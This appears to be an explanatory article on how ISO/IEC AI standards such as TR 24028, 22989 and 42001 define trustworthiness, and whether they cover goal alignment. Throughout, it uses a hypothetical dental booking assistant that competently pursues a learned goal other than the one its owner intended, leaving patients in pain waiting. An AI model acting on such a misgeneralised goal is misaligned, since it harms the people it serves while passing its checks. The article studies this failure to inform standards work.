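# How ISO/IEC AI standards define trustworthiness, and whether they cover goal alignment

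## What are the ISO/IEC AI standards, and what is goal alignment?

The ISO/IEC AI standards are international documents that define terms for artificial intelligence and describe how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems. Two bodies in Geneva publish them jointly: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Companies cite the standards in contracts, and certification firms audit against one of them, ISO/IEC 42001. Much of the vocabulary concerns whether people can rely on an AI system. The central term is "trustworthiness", which roughly means the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

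AI safety researchers use "goal alignment" to mean a match between the aims an AI system acts on and the aims its designers or users had in mind. A system can work very well and still pursue aims they did not intend. Whether the ISO/IEC standards cover such a failure depends on how their definitions are worded and on which document contains each definition, because the documents differ in force.

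### Who writes the standards

ISO and IEC run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) describes the committee as the place within ISO and IEC for information technology standards that apply across domains. Its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO tasks SC 42 with running JTC 1's programme of AI standards and guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Committees for lifts, medical equipment and nuclear instrumentation all have access to SC 42's documents, so its definitions can spread to fields far from information technology.

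Countries take part through their national standards bodies. A national body typically runs a "mirror committee" that follows the international work, comments on drafts and supplies experts. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence*, India's mirror committee, LITD 30, has members from government, industry, universities and consumer organisations, and only they may contribute to SC 42 for India. The compendium also reports that 73 countries have experts in SC 42.

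A small group of experts prepares a draft, which then goes to the subcommittee, whose members comment until they reach consensus. ISO uses "consensus" to mean that no important interested group maintains its opposition on a point of substance, so unanimity isn't required. The text then becomes a Draft International Standard and goes out to the national bodies. Under the procedure ISO (2026) described early this year, at least 75% of the bodies casting a vote must approve it, and a final draft faces a confirmation vote on the same terms. The rules have since changed. In May, ISO (2026) announced that a single set of directives would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements from 5 October. Under the new rules, a project lapses if it doesn't reach approval within 36 months, though an International Standard or an amendment to one can get a single extension of up to 12 months.

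Each definition has to be acceptable to dozens of delegations, which is probably why many are short and general. Outside organisations can also follow the work as "liaisons". These include the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI. No liaison is devoted mainly to alignment research. That is weak evidence about what the drafters know, since alignment researchers could sit on a national committee, but it is consistent with a vocabulary that grew out of software quality, security and product safety.

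### Which documents can impose requirements

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding, but some types have more authority than others.

An International Standard has gone through the full vote and may contain requirements, which the drafters mark with the verb "shall". A Technical Specification may also contain requirements, but it is provisional. Committees publish one when the subject is still developing or when they cannot gather enough support for a full standard. A Technical Report contains no requirements and instead surveys a field or collects information. ISO and IEC also issue Guides. The relevant one here, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, covers how people who draft standards should deal with safety.

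Standards writers call text "normative" if it counts towards conformity and "informative" if it only explains or advises. A Technical Report is entirely informative, while an International Standard usually contains both kinds of text. In ISO/IEC 42001, for example, Annex A (control objectives and controls) and Annex B (guidance on implementing the controls) are normative. Annex C, a list of organisational objectives and risk sources that an organisation might consider, is informative. If a phrase occurs only in Annex C, it is part of the standard, but an auditor cannot fault a company for ignoring it.

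The table lists the relevant documents. Their status is taken from ISO's list of SC 42 projects as of June 2026, except for ISO/IEC Guide 51, which belongs to ISO's consumer policy committee. BSI, the British national body, still listed Guide 51 as current in September 2026.

| Document | Year | Type | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | International Standard | Defines AI terms and explains AI concepts | Published; two amendments in preparation |
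| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | 2020 | Technical Report | Surveys threats to trustworthiness and ways to establish it | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | International Standard | Sets requirements for an AI management system | Published |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | 2014 | Guide | Covers how standards writers should treat safety | Current; periodic review opened in October 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | 2021 | Technical Report | Gives an overview of robustness assessment for neural networks | Published |
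| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2023 | International Standard | Covers assessment by formal (mathematical) methods | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | None yet | Draft International Standard | Covers assessment by statistical methods | Vote on the draft closed; unpublished |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | 2024 | Technical Specification | Covers the controllability of automated AI systems | Published |

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) is the longest general treatment of trustworthiness among these documents. It covers transparency, controllability, safety, security and many other topics, but its scope excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. It is also one of the weakest of the documents, because it sets no requirements that a company could meet or fail to meet.

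ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary, has far more reach. ISO and IEC published it in July 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the published edition has no entry for "large language model", "foundation model" or "prompt". A draft amendment on generative AI would add all three. The vote on that draft closed in November 2025, and as of July 2026 BSI listed the standard as current but under review.

### How a gap in the vocabulary reaches the requirements

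A standard can make another document's content part of its own requirements by citing it as a "normative reference". ISO/IEC 42001 does this with the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989:2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts 42001 without changes, cites 22989 in clause 2 as its only normative reference. Under clause 3, the terms and definitions in 22989 apply, along with a list of 42001's own.

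42001's own list of terms begins with "organization", "interested party", "top management", "policy", "objective" and "risk". These are general management terms, and ISO uses the same core definitions in its management standards for quality, security and privacy. 42001 relies on 22989 to define what an AI system is and what makes one trustworthy. The introduction to 42001 describes processes for managing trustworthiness concerns, such as safety, fairness and transparency, as crucial. Where 22989 defines such a term, 42001 uses that definition unchanged.

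If 22989 has no term for a mismatch between a system's aims and its designers' aims, 42001 had no existing term to take from it. 42001 could still have defined its own term or used ordinary words, since an undefined word in a standard keeps its dictionary meaning. A company can also include alignment in its own AI policy, and so in its management system. But no shared definition introduces the subject, and auditors who look for it have no common wording to work from.

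Correcting the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 might not immediately correct ISO/IEC 42001, which relies on it. Clause 2 of 42001 cites the 2022 edition of 22989, and a dated reference covers only the cited edition. But clause 3 cites 22989 without a year, and an undated reference covers the latest edition, including its amendments. One could therefore argue either way about whether a correction would apply to 42001 automatically.

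The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the vocabulary unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The national bodies of 34 countries had to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards by December 2023.

### What alignment and misalignment mean

An AI system is aligned when the aims it acts on match those its designers or users intend, and misaligned when they don't.

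A dental surgery might use an AI assistant to book appointments, with the owner wanting urgent patients to get the early slots. The assistant answers every message at once, refills cancelled slots within minutes and never double-books. Yet it keeps giving the early slots to healthy people who want a check-up, while patients with toothache wait until the afternoon. An engineer looking for a bug wouldn't find one. The assistant is pursuing a goal well, but not the one the owner wanted. If it double-booked every Tuesday because someone had set its clock wrongly, that would be an ordinary fault, which could be explained without mentioning goals.

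A learned goal here means the aim that best explains what a system does across many situations, so using the term does not commit anyone to a view about machine minds. The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 has a similar disclaimer that words such as "understanding" and "decisions" are not meant to anthropomorphize AI systems.

The definition also doesn't depend on whether the intended aims are good. If a fraudster builds a system to find gullible pensioners and it does so, the system is aligned with the fraudster. Designers and users may want different things, and a system can be aligned with one but not the other, so a claim that a system is "aligned" needs to specify with whom.

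ISO/IEC's draft generative AI amendment, *Information technology* (2025), would describe AI alignment as an endeavour to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values, expectations and "human-centric objectives". This is broader than the definition above, and it describes an activity that people carry out rather than a relation between two sets of aims. The description appears in clause 5.18, on societal impact, and not in the list of defined terms. ISO/IEC 42001 adopts the "terms and definitions" in the vocabulary, so it is doubtful that this description would carry over as a definition even after the amendment is published.

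### Wrong specification and wrong learning

The dentist's assistant could have gone wrong in either of two ways, and from the waiting room they look the same.

Suppose the owner trained the assistant on a score that seems sensible: the share of early slots filled by the previous evening. Toothache tends to start overnight, while check-up patients are happy to book weeks ahead, so the assistant could score highly by filling the early slots with check-ups and leaving no room for emergencies. In that case, the assistant would have learned what the score rewarded, but the owner would have specified the wrong aim.

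Now suppose the score was right. Each week the owner scored the diary by how well the early slots had gone to the patients who most needed them. During training, patients in pain rang as soon as the phones opened at eight, before everyone else. "Serve the greatest need" and "serve whoever asks first" therefore produced the same diary and the same score, so training favoured neither rule. The assistant happened to learn the second. Then the surgery opened an online booking page at midnight. Healthy people who like to plan ahead took the early slots, and the assistant kept filling the diary as smoothly as before.

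Let *U* be the aim the owner intends, *R* the training objective (the score) and *G* the learned goal. In wrong specification, *R* differs from *U*, though *G* may match *R* perfectly. In wrong learning, *R* matches *U*, but *G* matches *R* only in the situations that came up during training. A system is aligned when *G* matches *U*, so either problem normally causes misalignment, and a system can have both. Researchers often call wrong specification "reward misspecification" or "outer misalignment", and wrong learning "goal misgeneralisation" or "inner misalignment".

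The difference matters because standards rely so heavily on documents. A careful reviewer can catch wrong specification by comparing the written score with what the owner says she wants and noticing that it leaves out emergencies. With wrong learning, the same reviewer would find no error in the documents, because the written score is correct and the error is in what the system learned. Finding that error takes either test cases in which greater need doesn't go with faster asking, or some way of examining the trained model directly.

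### A test for the definitions

We can test each term by asking whether its definition distinguishes a competent misaligned system from an aligned one. For example, two booking assistants may be equally skilled and equally free of faults, but one aims to serve the most urgent needs first, as the owner intends, while the other aims to serve people in the order they ask. If both assistants meet the definition, or both fail it, the term cannot express the difference between them.

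Failing this test doesn't make a definition bad, because most of these terms serve other purposes. Nobody would expect a definition of "accuracy" or "data quality" to identify a system's aims. The question is whether any of the terms does, alone or in combination.

The answer can also depend on when one asks. Until the online page opens, the two assistants turn the same phone calls into the same diary. Both assistants therefore meet a definition based on behaviour so far, and such a definition distinguishes them only once patients with toothache are already waiting. To distinguish them earlier, a definition would have to refer to what the system is aiming at, or to what it would do in situations that have not yet come up.

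## What does "trustworthy" mean in these standards?

ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which clause 5.1 presents as a working definition. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, adopted it in 2022, changing only "stakeholders'" to "stakeholder". As a result, ISO/IEC 42001 applies a definition that came from a report without requirements. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the SC 42 group on trustworthiness, reproduces both entries. It appears to mark the older one as deprecated, which makes little difference because the newer one has almost the same wording.

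The same definition opens ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022), a Technical Specification that covers information technology in general. In November 2019, an advisory group had asked ISO/IEC JTC 1 to adopt common trustworthiness terms for all its subgroups. So the definition has to work for a database or a router, which has no learned goals, as well as for a booking assistant.

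TR 24028 also defines "trust" as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a product or system "will behave as intended". Trust is therefore a state of the person, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. Clause 9.11.4 warns that very reliable systems encourage people to over-rely on them, and gives aviation as the example. Clause 5.2 says the public may base its trust on a "subjective pedagogical explanation" of how a system has behaved rather than on an objective check.

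The definition of trust mentions intention but, a little oddly, the definition of trustworthiness refers to expectations instead. The wording "ability to behave as intended" would have referred more directly to a system's aims. As written, the meaning of trustworthiness depends largely on whose expectations count and what an expectation is.

### Whose expectations count?

Almost anyone can be a stakeholder under ISO/IEC TR 24028, which defines the term as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes it is. Clause 6.2 lists nine roles, including data sources, developers, users, testing agencies and "the broader society". It also includes a list from business theory that counts the natural environment as a stakeholder, as a stand-in for future generations.

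This breadth is deliberate. Clause 6.1 explains that a system can affect people who have no needs or expectations regarding it, because having an expectation implies knowing something about the system beforehand. This is a fair reason to count such people as stakeholders, but it fits awkwardly with a definition that measures trustworthiness by expectations. For example, a man who phones a dental surgery with toothache may have no idea that software chose his appointment. He does expect the surgery to see him soon, and the definition can be stretched to cover that, although his expectation is about the surgery, not the software.

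Stakeholders also disagree. The healthy planner who books a check-up at midnight probably expects first come, first served, and the misaligned assistant gives her that while failing the owner. ISO/IEC don't rank the planner or the owner above the other. Clause 6.1 says it is insufficient to speak of "trustworthy AI" without specifying who trusts whom, and in which aspects of the system's development and use. This is close to the point that a system is always aligned *with* someone. The drafters hope shared terms will let stakeholders understand their differences and look for ways to settle them. Clause 6.4 adds that different moral worldviews, such as Western ethics, Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto, may lead to different views of trustworthy AI, and describes their influence as still relatively unexplored.

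### What is an expectation?

TR 24028 has no entry for "expectation", which in ordinary English can mean a prediction ("I expect rain") or a demand ("I expect you home by ten").

ISO/IEC use "expectation" to mean both a prediction and a demand. Clause 9.11.2, on managing expectations, is mostly about prediction. It says developers should be clear about what a system can realistically do, and for which inputs, so that trust doesn't collapse when the system falls short of unrealistic hopes. This is sensible advice about capability, but it has a strange result when applied to aims. The surgery could put up a notice that early appointments go to whoever books first, and the misaligned assistant would then meet expectations without being retrained. Clause 9.10.2.7 is closer to a demand. Where an AI system takes over a human task, users can expect work no worse than a human operator's, and third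 parties can expect it not to damage people or goods, and a notice would not remove either expectation.

ISO/IEC 42001 is more helpful. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" means customary for the organisation and its interested parties. Seeing patients in pain before check-ups is presumably customary among dentists, so the owner's expectation could count as a requirement even if she never wrote it down. A note to the same entry reserves "specified requirement" for one that somebody has stated, for example in a document, and this distinction matters for the last part of the definition of trustworthiness.

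### What does "verifiable" add?

In these standards, calling a system trustworthy requires evidence. ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its *specified* requirements. According to a note in ISO/IEC TS 5723, verifiability includes measurability and demonstrability by objective evidence.

Under this definition, anybody's expectations can count, stated or not, but an assessor can verify in this sense only those that someone has stated and found a way to measure. If the owner doesn't write down "pain before check-ups" because every dentist knows it, the misaligned assistant will pass every check even though it doesn't do what she expects.

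Suppose she does write it down, and an assessor arrives before the online page opens. The definition should in principle distinguish the two assistants already, because an ability covers situations that haven't come up yet, just as a swimmer keeps the ability to swim while on dry land. But the assessor needs evidence, and the two diaries are identical so far.

The word "ability" raises a further doubt. An assistant might be able to tell an emergency from a check-up and still not act on the difference. TS 5723 defines "capability" as a measure of an entity's capacity and ability "to achieve its objectives", and it counts systems as entities, so a misaligned assistant could be very capable in this sense. I wouldn't put too much weight on this doubt, since the natural reading of the definition is that a trustworthy system does meet the expectations, but the wording doesn't rule out a system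 that is able to meet them and doesn't.

Measurement was also an unsolved problem when the definition appeared. TR 24028 concludes that quantifiable measurements of quality that could help build trust in AI "are yet to be established".

### How TR 24028 is built

The body of ISO/IEC TR 24028 starts with existing frameworks (clause 5), then covers stakeholders (6), high-level concerns such as accountability and safety (7), vulnerabilities (8) and mitigation measures (9). One of its goals is to help standards writers find gaps in current standards.

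The frameworks in clause 5 come from older fields. They include a three-layer model of physical, cyber and social trust from the International Telecommunication Union, the SQuaRE series of software quality standards, general risk management, and hardware that protects code and data from tampering. ISO/IEC acknowledge that engineers developed SQuaRE for software that processes data "using explicit logic", and that it may need extending for AI. A reviewer can read the rules in explicit logic because somebody wrote them, but can't read a learned goal in the same way.

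Clause 8 takes its central term, "vulnerability", from information security, where it means a weakness that a threat can exploit. It lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks, stolen models, privacy threats, bias, unpredictability, opaqueness and hardware faults, along with problems in specifying, implementing and using AI systems. Clause 9 then offers controls for the "known AI vulnerabilities" in clause 8, so it would address a kind of failure missing from that list only by chance. The case of the dentist's assistant involves no attacker and no broken part, so it fits the security sense of "vulnerability" poorly. Clause 8 does loosen the term, noting that people also speak of pitfalls, root causes and challenges, and its passage on specification comes closest to the subject of wrong aims.

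Clause 5.1 describes two ways people have treated trustworthiness, one of which is as a non-functional requirement. Functional requirements concern what a system does, such as booking appointments, while non-functional requirements concern qualities like speed or security. Which patients get the early slots looks like a functional matter. If trustworthiness is non-functional, it seems to cover only how well a system does its job, not whether the job is the right one. But the same sentence in the clause mentions "emergent properties of a system", which could include a trained system's goals, since these arguably emerge from training rather than being written in by anyone.

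The other way to treat trustworthiness is as an organisational process, with measurable outcomes and key performance indicators. Such a process can detect a wrong aim if one of the indicators depends on that aim. The surgery might track double bookings, unfilled slots and response times, and see excellent figures every month even if the system's aim was wrong.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

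Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC TR 24028 proposes a quite different way to describe trustworthiness from a societal perspective, in terms of ability, integrity and benevolence. It cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and LePine in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* on trust, risk taking and job performance, so the three terms come from research on how people trust each other. The clause then gives examples of how people interpret each term for AI.

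Ability is the capability to do a specific task, such as finding a tumour in a medical image. Its attributes include robustness, safety and reliability.

The report first describes integrity as respect for "sound moral and ethical principles", or else as assurance that the AI system won't manipulate information maliciously. It then lists completeness, accuracy, certainty and consistency as attributes of integrity. These attributes describe good data, but it is hard to see how they would establish respect for moral principles. They seem to be based on the information security meaning of integrity, which the report's terms section gives as protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets.

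Benevolence is the extent to which people believe the system does good or, in other words, the extent to which it respects the principle "Do No Harm". It has no listed attributes.

Of the three, benevolence is the most closely related to what a system is disposed to do. In people, benevolence usually concerns motives, so a colleague can be benevolent but clumsy, or helpful for selfish reasons. The definition for AI covers what the system does and leaves out what it wants. It also depends on what people believe about the system, so it measures reputation as much as the system itself. Finally, it treats doing good as equivalent to not doing harm, although a system that never does anything satisfies only the second.

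Even so, the booking assistant shows why the term "benevolence" could have been useful. The misaligned assistant has ability, since it fills the diary quickly and without errors. It has integrity in the database sense, because its records are complete and accurate. Of the three terms, only benevolence covers the fact that it leaves people in pain until the afternoon.

No later clause develops the idea. Clause 9.7 returns to the same 2007 study but picks up only ability, which it breaks down into reliability, resilience and robustness. Other passages touch on related matters:

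- Clause 7.2 expects AI systems not to cause unintentional harm, but clause 5.3 has already placed safety under ability.
- Clause 8.9.1 uses "abuse" for setting up an automated system without adequate respect for the end user's interests, which is a failing of the people who set it up.
- Clause 9.2 notes that transparency lets stakeholders assess a system against the values they want it to uphold. This is probably the best opening for a test of benevolence, though the clause doesn't describe one.
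- Clause 9.10.5 mentions experiments in which people try to infer a robot's goals, as a way to measure how predictable the robot is.

The Technical Report doesn't define an attribute for benevolence, partly because it was a survey of current usage and a Technical Report can't impose a test. Inventing an attribute might also have been worse than having none, if companies had started reporting a meaningless score. Still, later committees inherited detailed material on ability and none on benevolence.

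### Which properties do the documents list?

Most of the practical meaning of "trustworthiness" comes from the lists of properties that accompany the term. The table compares four of these lists, taken from the note accompanying the definition in TR 24028, the section headings under clause 5.15 of ISO/IEC 22989, the introduction to 42001 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, and the note accompanying the definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723.

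| Property | TR 24028 (2020) | 22989, clause 5.15 (2022) | 42001, introduction (2023) | TS 5723 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Resilience | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Safety | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Quality | Yes | – | Yes (of data and of AI systems) | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | – | – | Yes |
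| Authenticity | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Availability | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Integrity | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Usability | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Controllability | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Robustness | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Fairness | – | Yes (with bias) | Yes | – |
| Explainability | – | Yes | – | – |
| Predictability | – | Yes | – | – |
| Accuracy | – | – | – | Yes |
| Wording that leaves the list open | "include, for instance" | None in the headings | "such as" | "include, for instance" |

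Only transparency appears in all four columns. Alignment appears in none, and neither does benevolence.

ISO/IEC 22989 effectively has two lists of trustworthiness properties. One is the headings in clause 5.15. The other is in a note to its definition of trustworthiness, which repeats the twelve properties from TR 24028, again with "include, for instance". Only reliability, resilience and transparency are on both lists. The page by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 reproduces entries from 22989 for five of the twelve properties in the note, but none for security, privacy, safety, integrity, authenticity, quality or usability. The group made the page to sort out how such characteristics relate across SC 42's standards, so its members evidently knew that the lists didn't match.

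### Does the definition include alignment?

The definition arguably covers goal alignment. The owner is a stakeholder who expects urgent patients to come first, and an assistant that serves the fastest caller doesn't meet her expectation. The definition doesn't limit expectations to speed or accuracy. The lists in TR 24028, TS 5723 and 42001 are all open-ended, and a note to the definition adds that different characteristics apply depending on the context, product and technology. A company could therefore treat alignment as a characteristic of trustworthiness without contradicting the standards.

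But the definition fits nearly any other complaint just as well. A clock error that double-books every Tuesday would also disappoint the owner, as would an ugly screen or a high price. An engineer told only that the system "failed to meet expectations" can't tell whether to look for a bug or a wrong goal. Whoever applies the definition must also decide which stakeholders to consult, which expectations to record and which characteristics to check. ISO/IEC TR 24028 sets no levels of trustworthiness, so it also leaves open how much is enough. A company could therefore never ask what goal its system pursues and still not contradict the standards.

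"Trustworthiness" is a vague headline term, but so is "quality", and quality engineers manage by using more specific terms under it. This seems right to me as a defence of the definition, but it means that the lists of specific properties have to supply the content. Committees have used the freedom this gives them to vary those lists. Robustness, controllability, accuracy, explainability, predictability and fairness all appear in later documents but not in the 2020 note. None of these additions names a system's aims. Someone could assess every property in the table without asking which patients the assistant is trying to put first, unless assessing one of the more specific terms, such as safety or controllability, led them to that question.

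## Do goals, intentions or alignment appear in the text?

The lists of trustworthiness properties leave out a system's aims, but the definitions and running text could still cover them. The table gives the results of a quick search for "alignment", "goal", "intent" and "objective" in clauses 1 to 10 and Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 24028; the introduction and first fifty definitions (3.1.1 to 3.2.15) of ISO/IEC 22989; and the introduction and opening definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), plus one control from its Annex A. "None" applies only to those parts.

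| Word | TR 24028 (2020) | 22989 (2022) | 42001 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | With "societal norms and value", in a description of outside work (Annex A) | None | Among management standards; between an organisation's policies (control A.2.3) |
| Goal | A system's goals (6.1) and a robot's goals (9.10.5); elsewhere the goals of people, documents and explanations | In six definitions, including AI agent, autonomy and task | Listed as another word for "objective" |
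| Intent, intention | Of an AI system (9.10.5, 9.11.3) and of AI applications (10) | "User intentions", in the definition of semantic computing | Of an organisation, in the definition of policy |
| Objective | Of organisations and of controls | "Human-defined objectives", in the definition of AI system | A result to be achieved |

Of the four words, "alignment" is the least helpful, because both of its uses in ISO/IEC 42001 are about documents matching other documents. The first refers to the clause numbering and core terms that ISO's management standards share, which let a company run its quality, privacy and AI management systems together. The second, in control A.2.3, concerns whether a company's AI policy fits its other policies.

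Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 24028 is closer to the subject. It surveys related work on societal issues, including the analysis of "ethically aligned design" by the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. According to the annex, the IEEE's work offers relevant input on several topics, among them alignment with societal norms. The annex's sentence about this opens with "So, while it offers relevant input" but has no main clause, so the drafters' reservation about the work is missing. The annex explains that much of this outside work is on a higher level than standards for judging how far to trust a particular product. The drafters evidently knew of alignment as a topic in 2020 but regarded it as mainly for other organizations to address.

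Even if they had adopted the phrase, it would have meant something different from goal alignment. Serving people in the order they ask is an accepted social norm. The misaligned booking assistant follows that norm but doesn't do what the dentist who owns it intended.

### Where a machine has a goal

ISO/IEC TR 24028 uses the word "goal" about a dozen times, mostly in ordinary ways, such as for the goals of software tests. Two passages attribute goals to a machine. Clause 6.1 says that some stakeholders may be unaware of the "existence, goals or capabilities of the system", which presupposes that a system has goals. Clause 9.10.5, on predictability, describes researchers asking people to infer a robot's goals, or timing how long a user takes to work out an AI system's intention. Neither passage compares the machine's goals with the goals its designers intended.

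Clause 9.11.3 recommends product labels that declare the "intent/purpose" of an AI system. These labels are useful to buyers, but the supplier writes them and can only declare the purpose it knows about. The dentist's supplier would in good faith label both booking assistants "gives early slots to urgent patients", and the label would be wrong for one of them.

The conclusions in clause 10 contain perhaps the most suggestive phrase. According to them, people may lack trust in the reliability, effectiveness, fairness and "even the intent" of AI applications. The word "even" suggests that the drafters regarded doubts about intent as more serious, or more surprising, than the others. But the phrase could equally refer to the intent of the company behind an application, since people often distrust a product because they distrust its maker. The explanation that follows gives bias, unpredictability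 and opaqueness as examples of the vulnerabilities that can drive such concerns, and does not mention the possibility that an application might have the wrong aim.

### How clause 8.7 comes close to misalignment

Clause 8.7 of ISO/IEC TR 24028, on challenges in specifying AI systems, has the report's best account of how a system's behaviour can depart from what people wanted. It starts from the claim that most failures in products of any kind originate in the specification phase and are difficult or impossible to correct later.

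The clause then describes how an idea becomes a product. Someone writes down their "mental concepts" of what the system should do as a specification. The person who builds the system has to interpret it, which creates a "first mismatch between the ideal specification and the final design". Machine learning creates "further mismatches", because the final algorithm depends on concepts that training derives from data.

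The further mismatches are very close to wrong learning. In the notation used earlier, *U* is the aim the owner intends, *R* is the training objective and *G* is the learned goal. The first mismatch, between what somebody has in mind and what the builder makes of it, is roughly a gap between *U* and *R*. Training can then open a gap between *R* and *G*. The clause thus allows for the possibility that a developer might understand the dentist perfectly, choose the right score, and still end up with a system that has learned something else. It attributes this to how machine learning works, so it can happen without a careless engineer or an attacker.

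Clause 8.7 differs in that it concerns "concepts", which are broader than aims. Suppose an assistant gives early slots to the most urgent dental patients but counts mild sensitivity to cold as an emergency. It has the right aim but a poor concept of urgency. Another assistant might recognise emergencies reliably but give the slot to whoever rang first. Both are mismatches under the clause, which doesn't provide a way to distinguish them. An engineer would need to know which problem an assistant has, because better examples of dental emergencies might fix the first assistant but not the second.

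The clause also treats the mismatches as sources of failure, and it describes failure in fairly conventional terms. Its guidance on machine learning hazards is for analysts to consider bias in the training data and "erroneous training of the algorithm". Neither explains why the two booking assistants differ, since both learned from the same calls with the same score and method.

The training data was biased in a sense. Clause 8.4 lists coverage bias among the sources of bias, and the calls never included a case in which a healthy person asked before a patient in pain. This gap made it possible for the assistant to learn the wrong goal, and a team that looked for coverage bias might have prevented it. But the assistant that learned the right goal had the same gap in its training data, so identifying the bias doesn't show which goal a system acquired.

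The next clause, 8.8, also comes close to describing misalignment. It covers target leakage, which happens when training data contains information about the answer that the system won't have in real use. A model can then appear very accurate in evaluation but perform poorly once people rely on it. The dentist's case is a little similar, because the time of a call indicated pain during training and stopped doing so when the online page opened. However, the assistant still receives the time of each request. Target leakage also shows up as poor performance at the task, whereas the misaligned assistant keeps filling the diary smoothly.

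### Does clause 8.7 require anyone to specify aims?

Clause 8.7 says that "specifying the aims and the level of explainability" would be an important part of any AI system specification. On a quick reading, this means developers should write down what the system is for and, separately, how explainable it should be.

The "aims" in this sentence are probably the aims of an *explanation*, such as helping a patient to understand why she got a late appointment. The sentence refers readers to clause 9.3, on explainability, and its wording almost exactly matches two headings there, "Aims of explanation" (9.3.2) and "Levels of explainability" (9.3.6). If so, the sentence doesn't mention the aims of the system.

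Even on the more generous reading, the sentence would help only when the specification is wrong, but the clause has just described how training can depart from a correct specification.

The remedy in clause 8.7 is testing. Because of "the sum of these uncertainties", a specification needs requirements that people can verify and validate by testing the finished product. Whether testing catches the misaligned assistant depends on the test cases. Both assistants pass if every test call comes from the era of telephone booking, but only the aligned one passes if a test has a healthy patient booking at midnight and a patient in agony ringing at eight.

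Under clause 8.7, a complete analysis takes account of changes to the deployment environment and of different user groups. This advice could lead a team to the second test, since an analyst who followed it might well ask what would happen if the surgery began to take bookings online. The clause could be useful for a small system with one obvious change ahead.

The clause calls a complete and correct specification essential for AI systems, because they solve complex tasks in varied environments. Completeness is difficult, however, because an AI system in an open and changing environment may encounter an almost infinite number of configurations (clause 9.10.2.5). Nobody can list them all, so some situations will go untested, and a wrong goal could remain hidden there. Clause 9.10.2.1 adds that testers of AI components often struggle to tell whether the system passed, which software engineers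 call the "oracle problem".

Clause 9 has subclauses on bias, opaqueness, privacy and hardware faults, but none on mismatches between a specification and a trained system. Clause 5.4 doesn't help much either. It lists "improper specification" and "deficient implementation" among the challenges a risk manager should control. "Improper specification" reasonably describes wrong specification, but wrong learning would have to go under "deficient implementation", even though the developers implemented everything correctly.

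### "Human-defined objectives" and "its goals"

ISO and IEC changed how they defined AI between the two documents. TR 24028 defines AI as the capability of an engineered system to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills, and an AI system as any system that uses AI. Purpose appears only in the general definition of "system", which refers to "one or more stated purposes".

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The standard's introduction uses the same wording to describe AI as a field.

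The word "for" in this definition can't be intended to mean that the outputs actually serve the objectives that humans defined. If it did, the misaligned booking assistant wouldn't be an AI system, because its outputs serve a different end. And since 42001 takes its vocabulary from 22989, a company could escape the management standard by building a system that pursued the wrong aim.

"For" more naturally describes what the system is *meant* to do, just as a tool for cutting glass is still a glass cutter when it is blunt. On this reading both assistants are AI systems, since the dentist defined an objective for each. The definition therefore requires humans to set objectives but doesn't require the system to act on them.

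The definition of an AI agent describes something automated that senses its surroundings, responds to them and "takes actions to achieve its goals". Grammatically, the goals belong to the agent, and the drafters don't specify where they came from. They could have called the goals "human-defined", as they did with objectives three entries later.

If "its goals" means the goals people have assigned to the agent, then an agent that pursued something else would no longer be an agent, which is the same absurd result as before. If it means the goals the agent acts on, the definition fits both booking assistants. Neither reading shows whether the goals are the right ones.

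With these two entries, 22989 has nearly all the vocabulary it needs to describe misalignment. "Human-defined objectives" are the intended aims, and "its goals" are the aims the system acts on. However, the standard doesn't relate the two. It defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" without mentioning AI systems, so the phrase "human-defined" doesn't extend to the agent's goals.

"Goal" also has no entry of its own among the AI terms. It occurs in six of their definitions, often with no indication of whose goal it is. A task is an "action required to achieve a specific goal", and planning composes a set of actions to reach "a specified goal", but neither entry identifies who specified the goal. The examples of tasks are technical, such as classification and ranking. In that sense both booking assistants perform the same task, because both rank patients competently. The definition also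 permits taking the goal to be "see urgent patients first", in which case only one of them performs the task.

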